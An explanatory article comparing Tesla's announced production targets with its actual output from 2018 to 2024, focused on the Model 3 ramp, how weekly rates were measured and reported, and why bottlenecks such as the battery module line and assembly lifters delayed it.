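# Tesla's production targets and its actual output, 2018 to 2024

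## What a production rate measures and how Tesla reported it

Tesla is an American manufacturer of electric cars, batteries and solar equipment. Between 2018 and 2024, the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly announced how many cars it would build per week or per year, and by what date. Comparing these targets with the factories' actual output takes care, because "cars per week" can mean several things and Tesla used the phrase in most of those senses.

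Tesla was small when the period began. In 2016 it built 83,922 cars and delivered about 76,230, according to the company release that Electrek (2017) reprinted. All were either the Model S, a large luxury saloon on sale since 2012, or the Model X, a sport-utility vehicle. Musk's goal for 2018 was 500,000, roughly six times as many, as Fox Business' *Tesla Misses 2016 Sales Goals* (2017) noted. The growth was to come from the Model 3, a smaller saloon that Tesla (2017) priced from $35,000 and began building in July 2017. The Model Y (a compact sport-utility vehicle), the Cybertruck (a pickup) and the Semi (a heavy lorry) followed. In 2024 Tesla built 1,773,443 vehicles, about 21 times the 2016 figure.

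Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded Tesla in 2003. Musk joined as an investor in February 2004, providing almost 90 per cent of a $7.5 million funding round, and became chairman and largest shareholder, according to Fortune (2024). He became chief executive in 2008. Eberhard, who was no longer at the company, sued him in 2009, partly for calling himself a founder. Press releases from Eberhard's time in charge had named only two founders, according to Greentech Media's *As Tesla Settles Lawsuit, Five Founders Emerge*. They settled later that year on terms that the Los Angeles Times (2009) described as confidential. According to Electrek, the settlement allows five people to call themselves co-founders: Eberhard, Tarpenning, Ian Wright, J.B. Straubel and Musk.

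Tesla's car-making sites at the end of 2024, with the capacity that Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* (2025) listed for each, were these:

| Site | Products | Installed capacity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont, California | Model S and Model X | 100,000 |
| Fremont, California | Model 3 and Model Y | over 550,000 |
| Shanghai, China | Model 3 and Model Y | over 950,000 |
| Berlin-Brandenburg, Germany | Model Y | over 375,000 |
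| Texas | Model Y | over 250,000 |
| Texas | Cybertruck | over 125,000 |
| Nevada | Batteries and drive units; Semi in pilot production | none listed for vehicles |

### Capacity, production and deliveries

Installed capacity is a company's estimate of how many vehicles its lines could build in a year. The capacities in the table add up to at least 2.35 million vehicles, while output in 2024 was about three quarters of that. Elsewhere in the same update, Tesla put its maximum capacity at "close to three million". Tesla cautions under the table that installed capacity does not equal the current production rate, and that limits may emerge as a plant approaches capacity. The listed capacities also barely change with output. Those for the Model 3 and Model Y in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) are identical to those of late 2024, although quarterly production of the two cars had fallen from 436,718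 to 394,611.

Production is the number of vehicles completed at the factory in a given period. Tesla counts a car as delivered only once the buyer has it and all the paperwork is correct. Weeks can pass between the two events, so either count can be higher in a given quarter. In the first quarter of 2019, when Tesla began shipping the Model 3 to Europe and China, Tesla (2019) reported building 62,950 of them and delivering about 50,900. Tesla (2018) counted 11,166 finished Model 3s on their way to customers at the end of June 2018, which helped deliveries exceed production in the following quarter.

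Other new cars go to showrooms or become loan vehicles for customers whose cars are in the workshop. Tesla (2017) gave details of both uses in a July 2017 release, reissued because people were asking how many cars were in transit. Tesla promised to include the in-transit number in all future quarters, but the release for the fourth quarter of 2019 no longer had it.

Guidance, a company's official forecast of its own results, can refer to deliveries or production. In April 2019 Tesla (2019) complained that analysts "often conflated" deliveries, production and orders. In the same letter to shareholders, Tesla gave guidance of 360,000 to 400,000 deliveries for the year and said it might produce as many as 500,000 vehicles if the Shanghai plant reached volume production early in the fourth quarter, a schedule it called aggressive. Treating 500,000 as the year's guidance overstates it by at least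 100,000 vehicles and omits the Shanghai condition.

### One quarter, four weekly rates

A hypothetical factory builds 1,000 cars a week for the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, closes for two weeks to install better machines, then builds 2,000 a week for four weeks, 3,000 a week for two weeks, and 4,000 in the final week. On the best day of that final week, it completes 700 cars. Its total for the quarter is 22,000, and its manager could truthfully quote any of the following rates.

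| Method | Arithmetic | Cars per week | Annualised over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole quarter, stoppage included | 22,000 ÷ 13 | about 1,690 | 88,000 |
| Whole quarter, shutdown left out | 22,000 ÷ 11 | 2,000 | 104,000 |
| Last seven days | 4,000 | 4,000 | 208,000 |
| Best day, multiplied by seven | 700 × 7 | 4,900 | 254,800 |

The sustained rate is average output over the whole quarter, including stoppages. A burst rate is output in one unusually good week or day. An annualised rate scales a short period's output up to a full year, so it reflects anything unusual about that period. Here the highest annualised figure is almost three times the lowest, even though none of the figures is false.

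In the third quarter of 2018, Tesla built 53,239 Model 3s (Fortune, 2018), or about 4,100 a week. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had averaged roughly 4,300 a week, "excluding planned shutdowns", and had built 5,300 in the last week. When production is rising, the final week's rate may predict the next quarter's better than the quarterly average does, provided the factory can sustain it. Tesla's factory could not yet sustain 5,300 a week, and two quarters later its sustained rate was still only about 4,840.

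Some of Tesla's figures were weaker than a burst rate because they described machinery rather than finished cars. In its letter for the fourth quarter of 2018, Tesla (2019) wrote that every part of the Model 3 process had shown, over 24 hours, an "extrapolated rate of 7,000 vehicles per week". Each part had managed a pace of 1,000 a day, but not necessarily at the same time as the others, so the figure does not show that the factory built 1,000 cars in any one day. In the same letter, Tesla said it expected to reach a sustained rate of 7,000 a week at the end of 2019. A year later, Tesla (2020) reported a "run-rate capability" of more than 3,000 cars a week, excluding battery packs, at its new Shanghai plant, which had by then built just under 1,000 cars in total.

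Converting a weekly production rate into an annual one requires an assumption about holidays and shutdowns. At 5,000 cars a week, a factory makes 260,000 a year if it runs for 52 weeks and 250,000 if it runs for 50. Tesla (2018) used 50 weeks in its second-quarter letter, equating 7,000 vehicles a week with 350,000 a year. Electrek likewise converted 10,000 a week into 500,000 a year. Choosing 52 weeks instead of 50 changes the annual figure by 4 per cent, much less than the choice of which week's output to multiply.

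Annualising a full quarter is much safer. For the last quarter of 2019, Tesla reported an annualised rate of just over 415,000 vehicles for Fremont, about what the plant had produced in 2006, its peak year under its previous operator, NUMMI. Subtracting Shanghai's first thousand or so vehicles from the company's output for the quarter, 104,891, and multiplying by four gives the same figure.

### The S-shaped ramp

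A new production line takes time to climb from its first vehicle to its intended rate. This climb is called the ramp, and a graph of weekly output over time usually looks like a stretched letter S. Tesla posted a drawing of the curve in July 2017 and wrote in its shareholder letter a few days later that Model 3 output would "begin slowly, grow exponentially, then start to tail off".

The reason is the bottleneck, the slowest step in a production system. A car needs all of its parts, so the slowest step limits the whole plant's output. Suppose a plant can weld 3,000 bodies a week and paint 2,500, but can assemble only 400 battery packs. It can then make only 400 cars a week. Fixing the battery line raises output to 2,500, about six times as many, and the paint shop becomes the new limit. Early repairs can bring jumps of this size. Later, when every step runs close to its design speed, each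 repair adds a few per cent and may cost more than the last. Teslarati (2017) quoted Melissa Schilling, a professor of management at New York University, making the same point about the top of the curve: "you've picked all the low-hanging fruit".

A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function,

r(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where r is the weekly rate at time t, K is the full rate, m is the date at which the line reaches half of it, and k sets the steepness. Well before m the rate grows by a nearly constant percentage each week, which is what "exponential" means here. Small errors of timing then become large errors of output. In February 2018 Tesla (2018) was aiming for 2,500 Model 3s a week by the end of March and 5,000 by the end of June, a doubling in three months. A factory following that path one month late would show about 80 per cent of the target on the day, and one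 running three months late would show half.

Tesla made this argument in its own defence. The February letter warned that it was difficult to forecast "specific production rates at specific points in time", and in May Tesla (2018) attributed this to the exponential nature of the ramp. The mathematics is right, but it explains why misses are big, not why they should all be in the same direction. A line could in principle run a month early and overshoot by a quarter.

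The S-curve also makes early trouble hard to recognise, because successful and failing production ramps both start with very few cars. Calculating the weekly rate that a forecast requires makes it easier. In August 2017 Tesla expected to build just over 1,500 Model 3s in the quarter ending in September. IndustryWeek calculated that, with 30 cars delivered in July, this forecast implied at least 170 a week by the end of September, and more if output followed an S-curve. Actual output averaged about 26 a week over the last two months of the quarter.

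As a ramp levels off, the burst rate and the sustained rate also converge. According to figures in Electrek (2018), Tesla built 9,766 Model 3s in the first quarter of 2018, about 750 a week, and quoted 2,020 for a single seven-day stretch. That burst was 2.7 times the average. By the third quarter the multiple had fallen to 1.3, and in its letter for that quarter Tesla described a move from a steep S-curve to "more gradual monthly improvements".

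### What Tesla published

Throughout the period, Tesla published total production and deliveries in a short release within days of each quarter's end, and a longer update with its accounts some weeks later. It also gave weekly production figures when it chose to, a practice that predates the Model 3. In July 2016, Tesla (2016) reported that it was producing just under 2,000 vehicles a week at the end of the second quarter; the average for the quarter was about 1,400 a week.

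Tesla regularly reported such figures during the Model 3 ramp, but the period they covered kept changing. According to Electrek (2018), Tesla reported making 793 cars in the last seven working days of 2017, a span that can be longer than a calendar week, and added that its lines had briefly run at a pace that "extrapolates to over 1,000" a week. Over the whole quarter, Tesla made 2,425 Model 3s, or fewer than 190 a week. Its release of 3 April 2018 used "the past seven days", which might not have ended with the quarter. For June 2018, Tesla reported 5,031 cars in the last seven days of the quarter.

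Tesla published weekly production figures only for weeks it selected, so nobody outside the company has the full series. Its record of 2,270 cars in April 2018, for instance, covered the seven days just before a planned shutdown. Tesla disclosed this and told shareholders to expect about ten days of stoppages in the quarter. To calculate the sustained weekly rate, readers have to wait for the quarterly total and divide it by 13.

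Tesla later reported less detail. The release for the fourth quarter of 2019 still listed Model 3 production separately, at 86,958, but gave no figure for the last week of the quarter. By the third quarter of 2020, Tesla (2020) was reporting the Model 3 and Model Y as one number. By the end of 2024 it used two groups, "Model 3/Y" and "Other models", which were still in its updates in 2026. Tesla continued to give weekly rates mainly as occasional milestones for a single plant, such as the 5,000 Model Ys a week that the Texas plant reached in May 2023, according to InsideEVs. Tesla's quarterly production tables do not split output by factory, so they cannot show whether Texas held that pace for a quarter or for a week.

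The grouped totals set an upper limit on each model's output. Tesla built 22,727 "Other models" in the last quarter of 2024, about 1,750 a week, and the group includes the Model S and Model X as well as the Cybertruck. The Cybertruck's sustained rate must therefore have been lower than 1,750 a week, even though Tesla's update for that quarter announced that production of its own battery cells had reached a rate sufficient for more than 2,500 Cybertrucks a week. The tables don't show how much lower, because they don't list the Cybertruck separately.

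## The Model 3: weekly targets and actual output, 2017 to 2019

Tesla began building the Model 3 in July 2017, as promised, but then missed most of the production rates it had announced for the car. The table lists the main targets in the order Musk or the company stated them. For weekly rates, the last column gives output for a single week near the deadline if Tesla published that figure, and otherwise the weekly average for the quarter.

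| Date of statement | Target | Deadline | Output at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Musk) | 100,000 to 200,000 cars in six months | End of 2017 | 2,685 |
| July 2017 (Musk) | 20,000 a month | December 2017 | 2,425 in the whole quarter |
| 2 August 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars in the quarter | End of September 2017 | 260 |
| 2 August 2017 | 5,000 a week | End of 2017 | 793 in seven working days |
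| 2 August 2017 | 10,000 a week | "At some point in 2018" | 4,723 (average, last quarter of 2018) |
| 1 November 2017 | 5,000 a week | Late March 2018 | 2,020 in seven days |
| 3 January 2018 | 5,000 a week | End of June 2018 | 5,031 in seven days |
| 7 February 2018 | 2,500 a week | End of March 2018 | 2,020 in seven days |
| 2 July 2018 | 6,000 a week | Late August 2018 | No figure for August; about 5,300 in the last week of September |
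| 1 August 2018 | 50,000 to 55,000 cars in the quarter | End of September 2018 | 53,239 |
| 1 August 2018 | 10,000 a week | "Sometime next year" | 6,689 (average, last quarter of 2019) |
| January 2019 | 7,000 a week, sustained, at Fremont | End of 2019 | About 6,600 (average, last quarter of 2019) |
| January 2019 | Over 500,000 a year, annualised | Between late 2019 and mid-2020 | 349,000 at best, Model Y included |
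| 24 July 2019 | 10,000 a week, all models | End of 2019 | 8,069 (average, last quarter of 2019) |

### The targets of 2016 and 2017

Tesla missed the oldest of these targets by the widest margin. In 2016 Musk offered "a rough guess" that Tesla would aim for 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of 2017, according to Asymco (2017), a business-analysis website. Tesla built 2,685 in those six months, less than 3 per cent of the lower figure.

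By early 2017 the company had switched its target from a total number of cars to a weekly rate. Asymco quotes Tesla's plan to exceed 5,000 cars a week "at some point in the fourth quarter" and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. In May, Tesla (2017) told shareholders its preparations were on track to support 5,000 a week at some point in 2017. A rate is easier to reach than a total, because one good week at the end of December would be enough to meet it. Asymco sketched a path to the new goal with 10,000 cars in October, 15,000 in November and 20,000 in December, for a total of 45,000, which is less than half the low end of Musk's guess.

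The December figure came from Musk, who tweeted in early July 2017 that production would grow exponentially, with 100 cars in August and more than 1,500 in September, and that it looked as if Tesla could reach 20,000 a month in December. That is about 4,500 a week, which is consistent with reaching 5,000 a week by New Year. On 2 August the company adopted much the same schedule, saying it was "confident" of building just over 1,500 Model 3s in the third quarter and of reaching a run rate of 5,000 a week by the end of the year. That rate was two and a half times Tesla's total output in the second quarter, when it built 25,708 vehicles, or about 2,000 a week, all of them Model S and Model X.

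Tesla had about 455,000 reservations for the Model 3 in August 2017. Building that many cars would take about 91 weeks at 5,000 a week, or about 46 weeks at 10,000 a week.

Tesla built 260 Model 3s in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it had forecast two months before the quarter ended. It delivered only 222. Green Car Reports (2018) mistakenly gave the production figure of 260 as deliveries.

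### 5,000 a week moves from December to June

On 1 November Tesla (2017) moved its target of 5,000 cars a week to late in the first quarter of 2018. Tesla reported that, in short bursts, the lines for drive units, seats, paint and stamping had each run at more than 1,000 units a week, while battery packs, body welding and final assembly had reached about 500. Even in a burst, Tesla could make only about a tenth of the weekly output it had promised for the end of December. It expected to close the gap fast because, it said, growth was "like a stepped exponential", with large jumps possible from one week to the next.

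Tesla also removed the date from its target of 10,000 a week and gave no new one for nine months. It wrote that it had always intended to add that capacity after reaching 5,000 a week, so that it could improve the automation and spend its money more efficiently. This is compatible with the August plan to reach 10,000 at some point in 2018, but it made the larger target depend on meeting the smaller one first.

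Tesla built 793 Model 3s in the last seven working days of 2017, 16 per cent of the 5,000 a week it had originally aimed to reach by the end of that year. It built 2,425 in the whole fourth quarter, according to the company release in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Q4 Numbers* (2018), so December's output was at most 12 per cent of Musk's figure of 20,000 for the month. In the same release, Tesla postponed the weekly target again, to the end of June, as SlashGear's *2,425 Tesla Model 3 Made In Q4 2017* (2018) reported. Automotive Fleet's *Tesla's Model 3 Falling Short of Production Goals* (2018) traced the deadline from the end of 2017 to March and then to June.

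In February Tesla was aiming to build 2,500 cars a week by the end of March, half of what it had promised in November for the same date. Electrek reported that Tesla built 2,020 in the seven days before its press release of 3 April, which was about four fifths of the reduced target. Tesla built 2,270 in its best week before a shutdown in mid-April, still below the target.

In August, November and January, Tesla's target of 5,000 Model 3s a week was five or six months away. Tesla then stopped postponing it, and in February it kept the end of June as the deadline. SlashGear's *Tesla Builds 9,766 Model 3 In Q1, Missing Musk's Target* (2018) reported that in April the company was still targeting "approximately 5,000 units per week in about three months". In May it was aiming to reach that rate "in about two months". The April and May statements both point to the start of July, although "approximately"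 and "about" gave the company some room on the number and the date. Tesla forecast well over very short periods. In April it expected to build 2,000 Model 3s in the next seven days, and it built more than that.

In May 2018, Tesla told shareholders that its forecast of a profit in the second half of the year depended mainly on reaching 5,000 Model 3s a week and on earning more from each one. It also planned to reach that rate before offering the version with the standard battery, the $35,000 car it had once expected to sell from November 2017.

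### The last week of June 2018

Tesla built 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June 2018, meeting the deadline it had set in January for reaching 5,000 a week. This was three months later than it had planned in November 2017 and six months later than in its August 2017 schedule. About a fifth of the week's cars came from a new assembly line, and Tesla expected its older line to reach 5,000 a week on its own "soon". The week accounted for 18 per cent of the quarter's Model 3 production. Tesla had averaged about 1,960 a week over the rest of the quarter.

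Dividing each quarter's output by 13 gives a weekly average, which shows how long the factory took to sustain the rate it had reached in a quarter's final week. A dash means that Tesla's shareholder letter for that quarter has no figure for the final week.

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Final week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 2,425 | 187 | 793 (seven working days) |
| Q1 2018 | 9,766 | 751 | 2,020 |
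| Q2 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 | 5,031 |
| Q3 2018 | 53,239 | 4,095 | 5,300 |
| Q4 2018 | 61,394 | 4,723 | – |
| Q1 2019 | 62,975 | 4,844 | – |
| Q2 2019 | 72,531 | 5,579 | – |
| Q3 2019 | 79,837 | 6,141 | – |
| Q4 2019 | 86,958 | 6,689 | – |

The totals from the third quarter of 2018 onwards come from Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) and *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020). The figure for the first quarter of 2019 is 25 cars higher than the one Tesla first announced. The total for the last quarter of 2019 includes just under 1,000 cars from Shanghai. Fremont alone averaged about 6,600 a week that quarter.

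In the quarter after the June week, Tesla built 53,239 Model 3s, an average of 4,095 a week, which was 19 per cent less than the 5,031 it built in that week. Tesla's own average of roughly 4,300 leaves out planned shutdowns, but these explain little of the shortfall. Dividing 53,239 by 4,300 gives 12.4 weeks, so Tesla excluded only about four days, and it still averaged well below 5,000 a week over the rest of the quarter. On 1 August Tesla reported that it had repeated the June rate of about 5,000 a week several times during July, so output in other weeks must have been much lower to bring the average down so far.

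Tesla first averaged more than 5,000 Model 3s a week over a full quarter in the second quarter of 2019, which began fifteen months after the deadline in its August 2017 schedule and ended eighteen months after it. By that measure, Tesla was more than a year late. If a single week at that pace is enough, it was six months late. In August 2017 Tesla described the target as a "run rate", which does not specify how long the pace had to last.

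Tesla's production rate in the last week of June 2018 was a good predictor of its Model 3 output over the following year. A chart in the company's January 2020 update labelled the end of that June as 5,000 a week, or 250,000 a year, and Tesla built 250,139 Model 3s in the next four quarters. The close match was partly luck, since Tesla's conversion assumes 50 weeks of work and a strong result in the last of those quarters made up for three that averaged less than 5,000 a week. But the plant was also still improving, which is why the June rate was a poor guide to the first three months even though it matched the full year.

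### A missed 6,000 and an accurate quarter

Two days after the June deadline, Tesla announced that it expected to make 6,000 Model 3s a week by late August, and it repeated that target on 1 August. It gave no figure for late August, but in the last week of September it built 5,300. Tesla did not report any week of 6,000 in its shareholder letters for the following year. Production first averaged 6,000 a week over a full quarter in the third quarter of 2019.

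Yet Tesla's other short-term forecast of 1 August was right. The company expected to build 50,000 to 55,000 Model 3s in the third quarter and built 53,239. The forecast was easier to make because a third of the quarter was already over. But it is hard to reconcile with the weekly target in the same letter. Building 5,000 a week until late August and 6,000 a week after that would produce about 70,000 cars in the quarter, and even a steady 5,000 a week would produce 65,000. The forecast works out at 3,850 to 4,230 a week. Tesla evidently allowed for stoppages and bad weeks in its volume forecast but not in its more widely reported weekly target.

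Tesla also met or nearly met several of its less ambitious forecasts from that year. It expected to deliver more Model 3s than it built in the third quarter, and it delivered about 2,800 more. In October it set no new weekly target and predicted only that quarterly Model 3 production would continue to increase; production rose by 15 per cent. Tesla aimed to deliver a total of 100,000 Model S and Model X cars in 2018, both of which it had been making for years, and delivered 99,475. It also made a profit in the third quarter, as it had forecast, earning $312 million even though its average output was well short of the 5,000 a week on which it had based the forecast.

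### Sustained rates, and help from Shanghai

The rapid growth in Model 3 output ended in the autumn of 2018. Average weekly output had quadrupled in the first quarter of that year, nearly tripled in the second and nearly doubled in the third. From then until the end of 2019, it grew by an average of about 10 per cent a quarter. Growth almost stopped in early 2019, when Tesla was introducing new versions of the car and had fewer working days and a supply problem.

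Growth of 10 per cent a quarter was too slow to meet the target of 10,000 a week. In August 2018 Tesla had again set a date for it, "sometime next year", and expected most of its production lines to be ready for that rate by the end of 2018. To reach it by the last quarter of 2019, Tesla would have needed to raise average output by about 20 per cent every quarter. It was also cutting its spending plans. In February 2018 it had expected to invest slightly more that year than the $3.4 billion of 2017. By May it projected just under $3 billion, and by August just under $2.5 billion, because it had decided to get more out of its existing Model 3 lines instead of adding entirely new ones. It eventually spent $2.1 billion. Investors following those figures had reason to doubt that Fremont would double its output within a year or so.

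In January 2019 Tesla (2019) set Fremont a target of 7,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year at a "sustained rate", a condition it had not attached to its earlier targets of 5,000 and 6,000. The goal of 10,000 a week remained, but 3,000 of those cars would now come from Shanghai, where Tesla had just started building a factory. In 2017 it had described the Fremont lines as dense enough to produce over 500,000 Model 3s a year, or about 10,000 a week, so the new plan cut Fremont's share by 30 per cent.

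The 10,000 target changed again in July, when Tesla (2019) aimed to build that many vehicles "of all models" per week by the end of 2019. The Model S and Model X accounted for about 1,100 vehicles a week at the time, so the change lowered the required number of Model 3s to about 8,900. Tesla also reported that all of its manufacturing equipment in Fremont had "demonstrated capability" of the 7,000-a-week rate.

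Such wording is easy to misread. Teslarati (2019) reported that Model 3 production had reached a sustained rate of 7,000 a week in the second quarter, but the average for the quarter was 5,579. The site also mistook the goal of 10,000 vehicles of all models for a goal of 10,000 Model 3s.

In its October 2019 update, Tesla did not mention the sustained rate, but it listed Fremont's installed capacity as 350,000 Model 3s a year, or 7,000 a week. In the quarter just ended, it had built them at an annual rate of about 319,000.

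In the last quarter of 2019, Fremont averaged about 6,600 Model 3s a week, 94 per cent of its 7,000 target. This was the narrowest miss of any weekly target in the table, and a rate is harder to hold for a full quarter than for one good week. Since output was still rising, the plant may have come nearer to 7,000 in late December, but Tesla published no figure for those weeks. Fremont did not sustain that quarterly rate from January to March 2020, when it and Shanghai together averaged about 6,700 cars a week, including the first Model Ys. Tesla missed its target of 10,000 vehicles a week across all models by a wider margin, averaging 8,069 in the last quarter of 2019, about a fifth below the target.

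### The test of 500,000 a year

In January 2019 Tesla also said that, "barring unexpected challenges" at Shanghai, it was targeting annualised output of more than 500,000 Model 3s at some point between the fourth quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This was a production rate, which one quarter with just over 125,000 Model 3s would have met, and not a forecast for any calendar year. Musk blurred this distinction in a tweet that February.

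Tesla built 86,958 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2019, or 348,000 annualised. From January 2020 it counted the Model 3 and Model Y together, so the later figures are upper limits on Model 3 output. The combined figure was 87,282 in the first quarter (Tesla, 2020) and 75,946 in the second, or 349,000 and 304,000 annualised. Even the best of these quarters was 30 per cent short of the target of 500,000 a year.

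At the end of 2019, most of the shortfall was at Shanghai. Fremont was building about 400 fewer cars a week than the 7,000 Tesla had assigned to it. Shanghai, which was supposed to add 3,000 a week, had only just started production and averaged fewer than 80 a week over the quarter.

The coronavirus pandemic makes Tesla's 2020 output harder to judge. Tesla mentioned "significant setbacks" at Shanghai in the first quarter, though the plant still set production records. Tesla (2020) reported that Fremont had closed for much of the second quarter. In the third quarter, just after the deadline, Tesla built 128,044 Model 3s and Model Ys, an annualised rate of 512,000. Without the pandemic, it might have reached that combined rate by the middle of the year. However, the target was for the Model 3 alone, and the combined totals do not show whether Tesla ever met it.

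In April 2019 Tesla wrote that it appeared "very likely" to be able to produce over 500,000 vehicles of all models in the twelve months to 30 June 2020. In July it was still aiming for that total, depending on when production increased in Shanghai. It built about 386,000. The closure of the Fremont factory explains only part of the shortfall. Tesla had made 303,718 vehicles in the first nine months, so it would have needed more than 196,000 in the last three, and its record for any quarter was 104,891.

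## Why the Model 3 ramp ran late

Two automated systems caused most of the delay. From the start of production until the spring of 2018, a battery module assembly line in Nevada limited how many cars Tesla could build. By the time Tesla had largely fixed that line, the main assembly line in Fremont was about to become the next limit, because the robots that carried parts to it were out of service too often. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week in June 2018, after returning workers to both processes and building another assembly line in a tent.

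### From battery cells to finished cars

Tesla makes the Model 3's battery packs at Gigafactory 1 in Nevada, where it groups cells into modules and fits four modules into an aluminium case. In Fremont, presses stamp sheet metal into panels, robots weld the panels into a body, and a paint shop coats it. The painted body then moves to general assembly, which adds everything else, from the wiring to the wheels. This includes the "marriage", the step that joins the body to its battery pack and drive unit, so the plant cannot finish any cars without packs.

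In autumn 2017, the module line was holding up production. Outside suppliers had done key parts of the first two of its four zones, and Tesla told shareholders in November that it had had to take over both and redesign them significantly. Tesla did not name the suppliers, whose account might differ. It blamed the combined complexity of the module and its automated manufacturing process, and said it had moved its best engineers to the problem. Other lines could already run in short bursts at rates far above the 26 or so cars a week that Tesla had been finishing. Workers assembled parts of some of those cars by hand, according to *Tesla Model 3 'Bottlenecks' Left Some Portions to Be Assembled by Hand* (Morris, 2017).

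Tesla tried to fix the battery module bottleneck in two ways at once. It had bought Grohmann Engineering, a German maker of factory automation, in late 2016. In February 2018 Musk said that Grohmann had designed a new automated module line, which needed to ship to Nevada in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Meanwhile Tesla set up several semi-automated lines and kept improving the original ones. In early May the German line was still not in place, but Tesla had largely cleared the bottleneck without it and expected to make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week before installing it. The semi-automated lines added labour, one of several reasons Tesla gave for expecting the Model 3's profit margin to stay slightly below its 25 per cent target in the medium term.

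### The lifters, the shutdowns and the tent

Tesla designed GA3, its main general assembly line, to use hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars. Tesla later said the lifters' "relatively high downtime" and the line's density had made the ramp much more complicated than it expected. Packing stations close together saves floor space but leaves little room for repairs, spare parts, or a worker to take over from a broken machine. Musk told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had got rid of a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that was not working.

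Tesla went back to using people in only a few places, which were parts of the module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of general assembly. Most of the factory, including stamping, welding and painting, stayed automated, but these few bottlenecks were enough to hold up the rest.

Tesla stopped production several times to work on the line, since engineers can do little to it while it is running. In the third week of April, it paused to fix several small faults it already knew about. That stoppage closed both the Fremont factory and the Nevada plant for much of a week, according to Ars Technica's *Experts say Tesla has repeated car industry mistakes from the 1980s*.

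Tesla also built a new general assembly line, GA4, so that it would not depend on GA3 alone to meet the June deadline. The Los Angeles Times reported in *An expert dismantled a Tesla Model 3* (2018) that Tesla built GA4 under a huge tent, using parts of the conveyor system it had torn out of GA3. GA4's layout resembled that of the Model S and Model X line, which relied much more on people.

GA4, the assembly line in the tent, made about 1,000 of the 5,031 Model 3s that Tesla built in the last week of June. GA3 must have made the other 4,000 or so, far more than the 2,270 the whole factory had built in its best week before the April shutdown. Repairs to GA3 and the lines that fed it therefore account for nearly two thirds of the increase and the tent for the rest, though Tesla would have missed its deadline again without the tent.

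The tent also gives some idea of what the automation in GA3 was worth. Tesla reported that quality and production cost were roughly equal on the two lines, and that general assembly, excluding components, made up about 3 per cent of the cost of a Model 3. Sandy Munro, whose firm takes cars apart to work out what they cost, estimated that a $50,000 version cost $34,700 to build. Three per cent of that is about $1,000, so even a line with no workers could not have saved more than about $1,000 a car. Tesla also wanted robots for other reasons, including speed, safety and a smaller factory, but in the spring of 2018 the lifters were slowing production.

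### Why the delays were hard to foresee

The slow battery module line hid problems in GA3. While the module line was producing enough for only a few hundred cars a week, Tesla could not run GA3 at several thousand, so the lifters' downtime mattered little. Tesla did not realize that GA3 would probably be a constraint until the second quarter of 2018, when the battery problem was mostly solved. There had been an early sign in Tesla's November 2017 letter, which listed final assembly among the lines that had reached only about 500 a week. But Tesla also wrote in that letter that it could not predict exactly when new bottlenecks would appear.

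Simple probability shows how such problems add up. As an illustration, suppose that a new car needs 20 subsystems, that each has a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 20 are ready is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 per cent. The result depends heavily on how reliable each part of the schedule is:

| Chance that each subsystem is ready | Chance that all 20 are ready |
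|---|---|
| 50% | about one in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Full production has to wait for the last subsystem. This explains why most misses should be delays, which the S-shaped curve does not. If 19 subsystems are ready a month early and one is a month late, the car is a month late. Even if 20 engineers each gave an honest date, as likely to be too late as too early, a plan built on those dates would almost certainly run late.

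The illustration is too pessimistic because it assumes that delays are independent. Subsystems often share a cause of delay, such as a shortage of engineers, so they tend to be late together or ready together. If a single cause determined whether every subsystem was ready, the chance that all 20 were ready would rise to 90 per cent. A company can also have people do a late machine's work for a while, as Tesla did. Even so, a planner could have done this arithmetic in 2017 and allowed time for something to fail, although nobody could have known that it would be the first two zones of the module line.

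A similar calculation applies to a line that is already running. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 30 linked stations each work 98 per cent of the time, breaking down independently, with no buffer of part-built cars between them. A buffer lets one station carry on for a while when another stops. Without buffers, one stopped station soon stops them all, so the line runs only when all 30 are working, which is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent of the time. A line designed to make 5,000 cars a week would make about 2,700. With very large buffers it could make about 4,900, but buffers take up space and cost money.

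The lifters made this worse by adding machines that could fail. If a line had 200 lifters that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, and any one failure stopped the line, the lifters alone would stop it 18 per cent of the time. Tesla never published the real figures. It had reduced the risk by designing the car so that general assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70 per cent fewer than on a conventional line. Having fewer steps reduces the chances of a failure, unless each step needs several robots.

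Automation also took away Tesla's usual way of making up for production problems, which was to add hours of labour. That had worked for the Model S and Model X, which were built with much less automation. On an earnings call in November 2017, Musk said that output fell severely when a machine on the Model 3 line did not work or worked poorly.

### What research on production ramps adds

Economists and engineers who study production ramps treat early trouble as normal. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) describes a period when a company poorly understands its new process, so it makes products slowly and rejects many of them. In the paper's model, the factory learns through deliberate experiments, such as stopping a line to try a different setting. Each experiment uses capacity that could have made products for sale, so managers have to keep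 choosing between experimenting and producing throughout the ramp.

Stopping production to improve the process can be worthwhile early in a ramp, even though prices are high and customers are most impatient then, because an early improvement benefits every unit that follows. Tesla's planned shutdowns fit this logic. At April's best rate of 2,270 cars a week, ten days without production meant about 3,200 fewer cars. If the repairs raised output to 5,000 a week, the factory would make up the loss in less than nine days. A ten-day stop at 5,000 a week that raised output by only 5 per cent would lose about 7,100 cars and take more than six months to make up.

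Terwiesch and Bohn also examine how speed affects quality, because a faster line makes more defective products. A line that makes 100 units an hour with 5 per cent defective produces 95 good ones, while a line that makes 120 with 25 per cent defective produces 90. Finally, they consider managers who misunderstand where learning comes from. The traditional learning curve ties improvement to the total number of units a factory has made. A manager who believes in it will run the line as hard as possible and leave little capacity for the experiments that, in Terwiesch and Bohn's model, improve the line.

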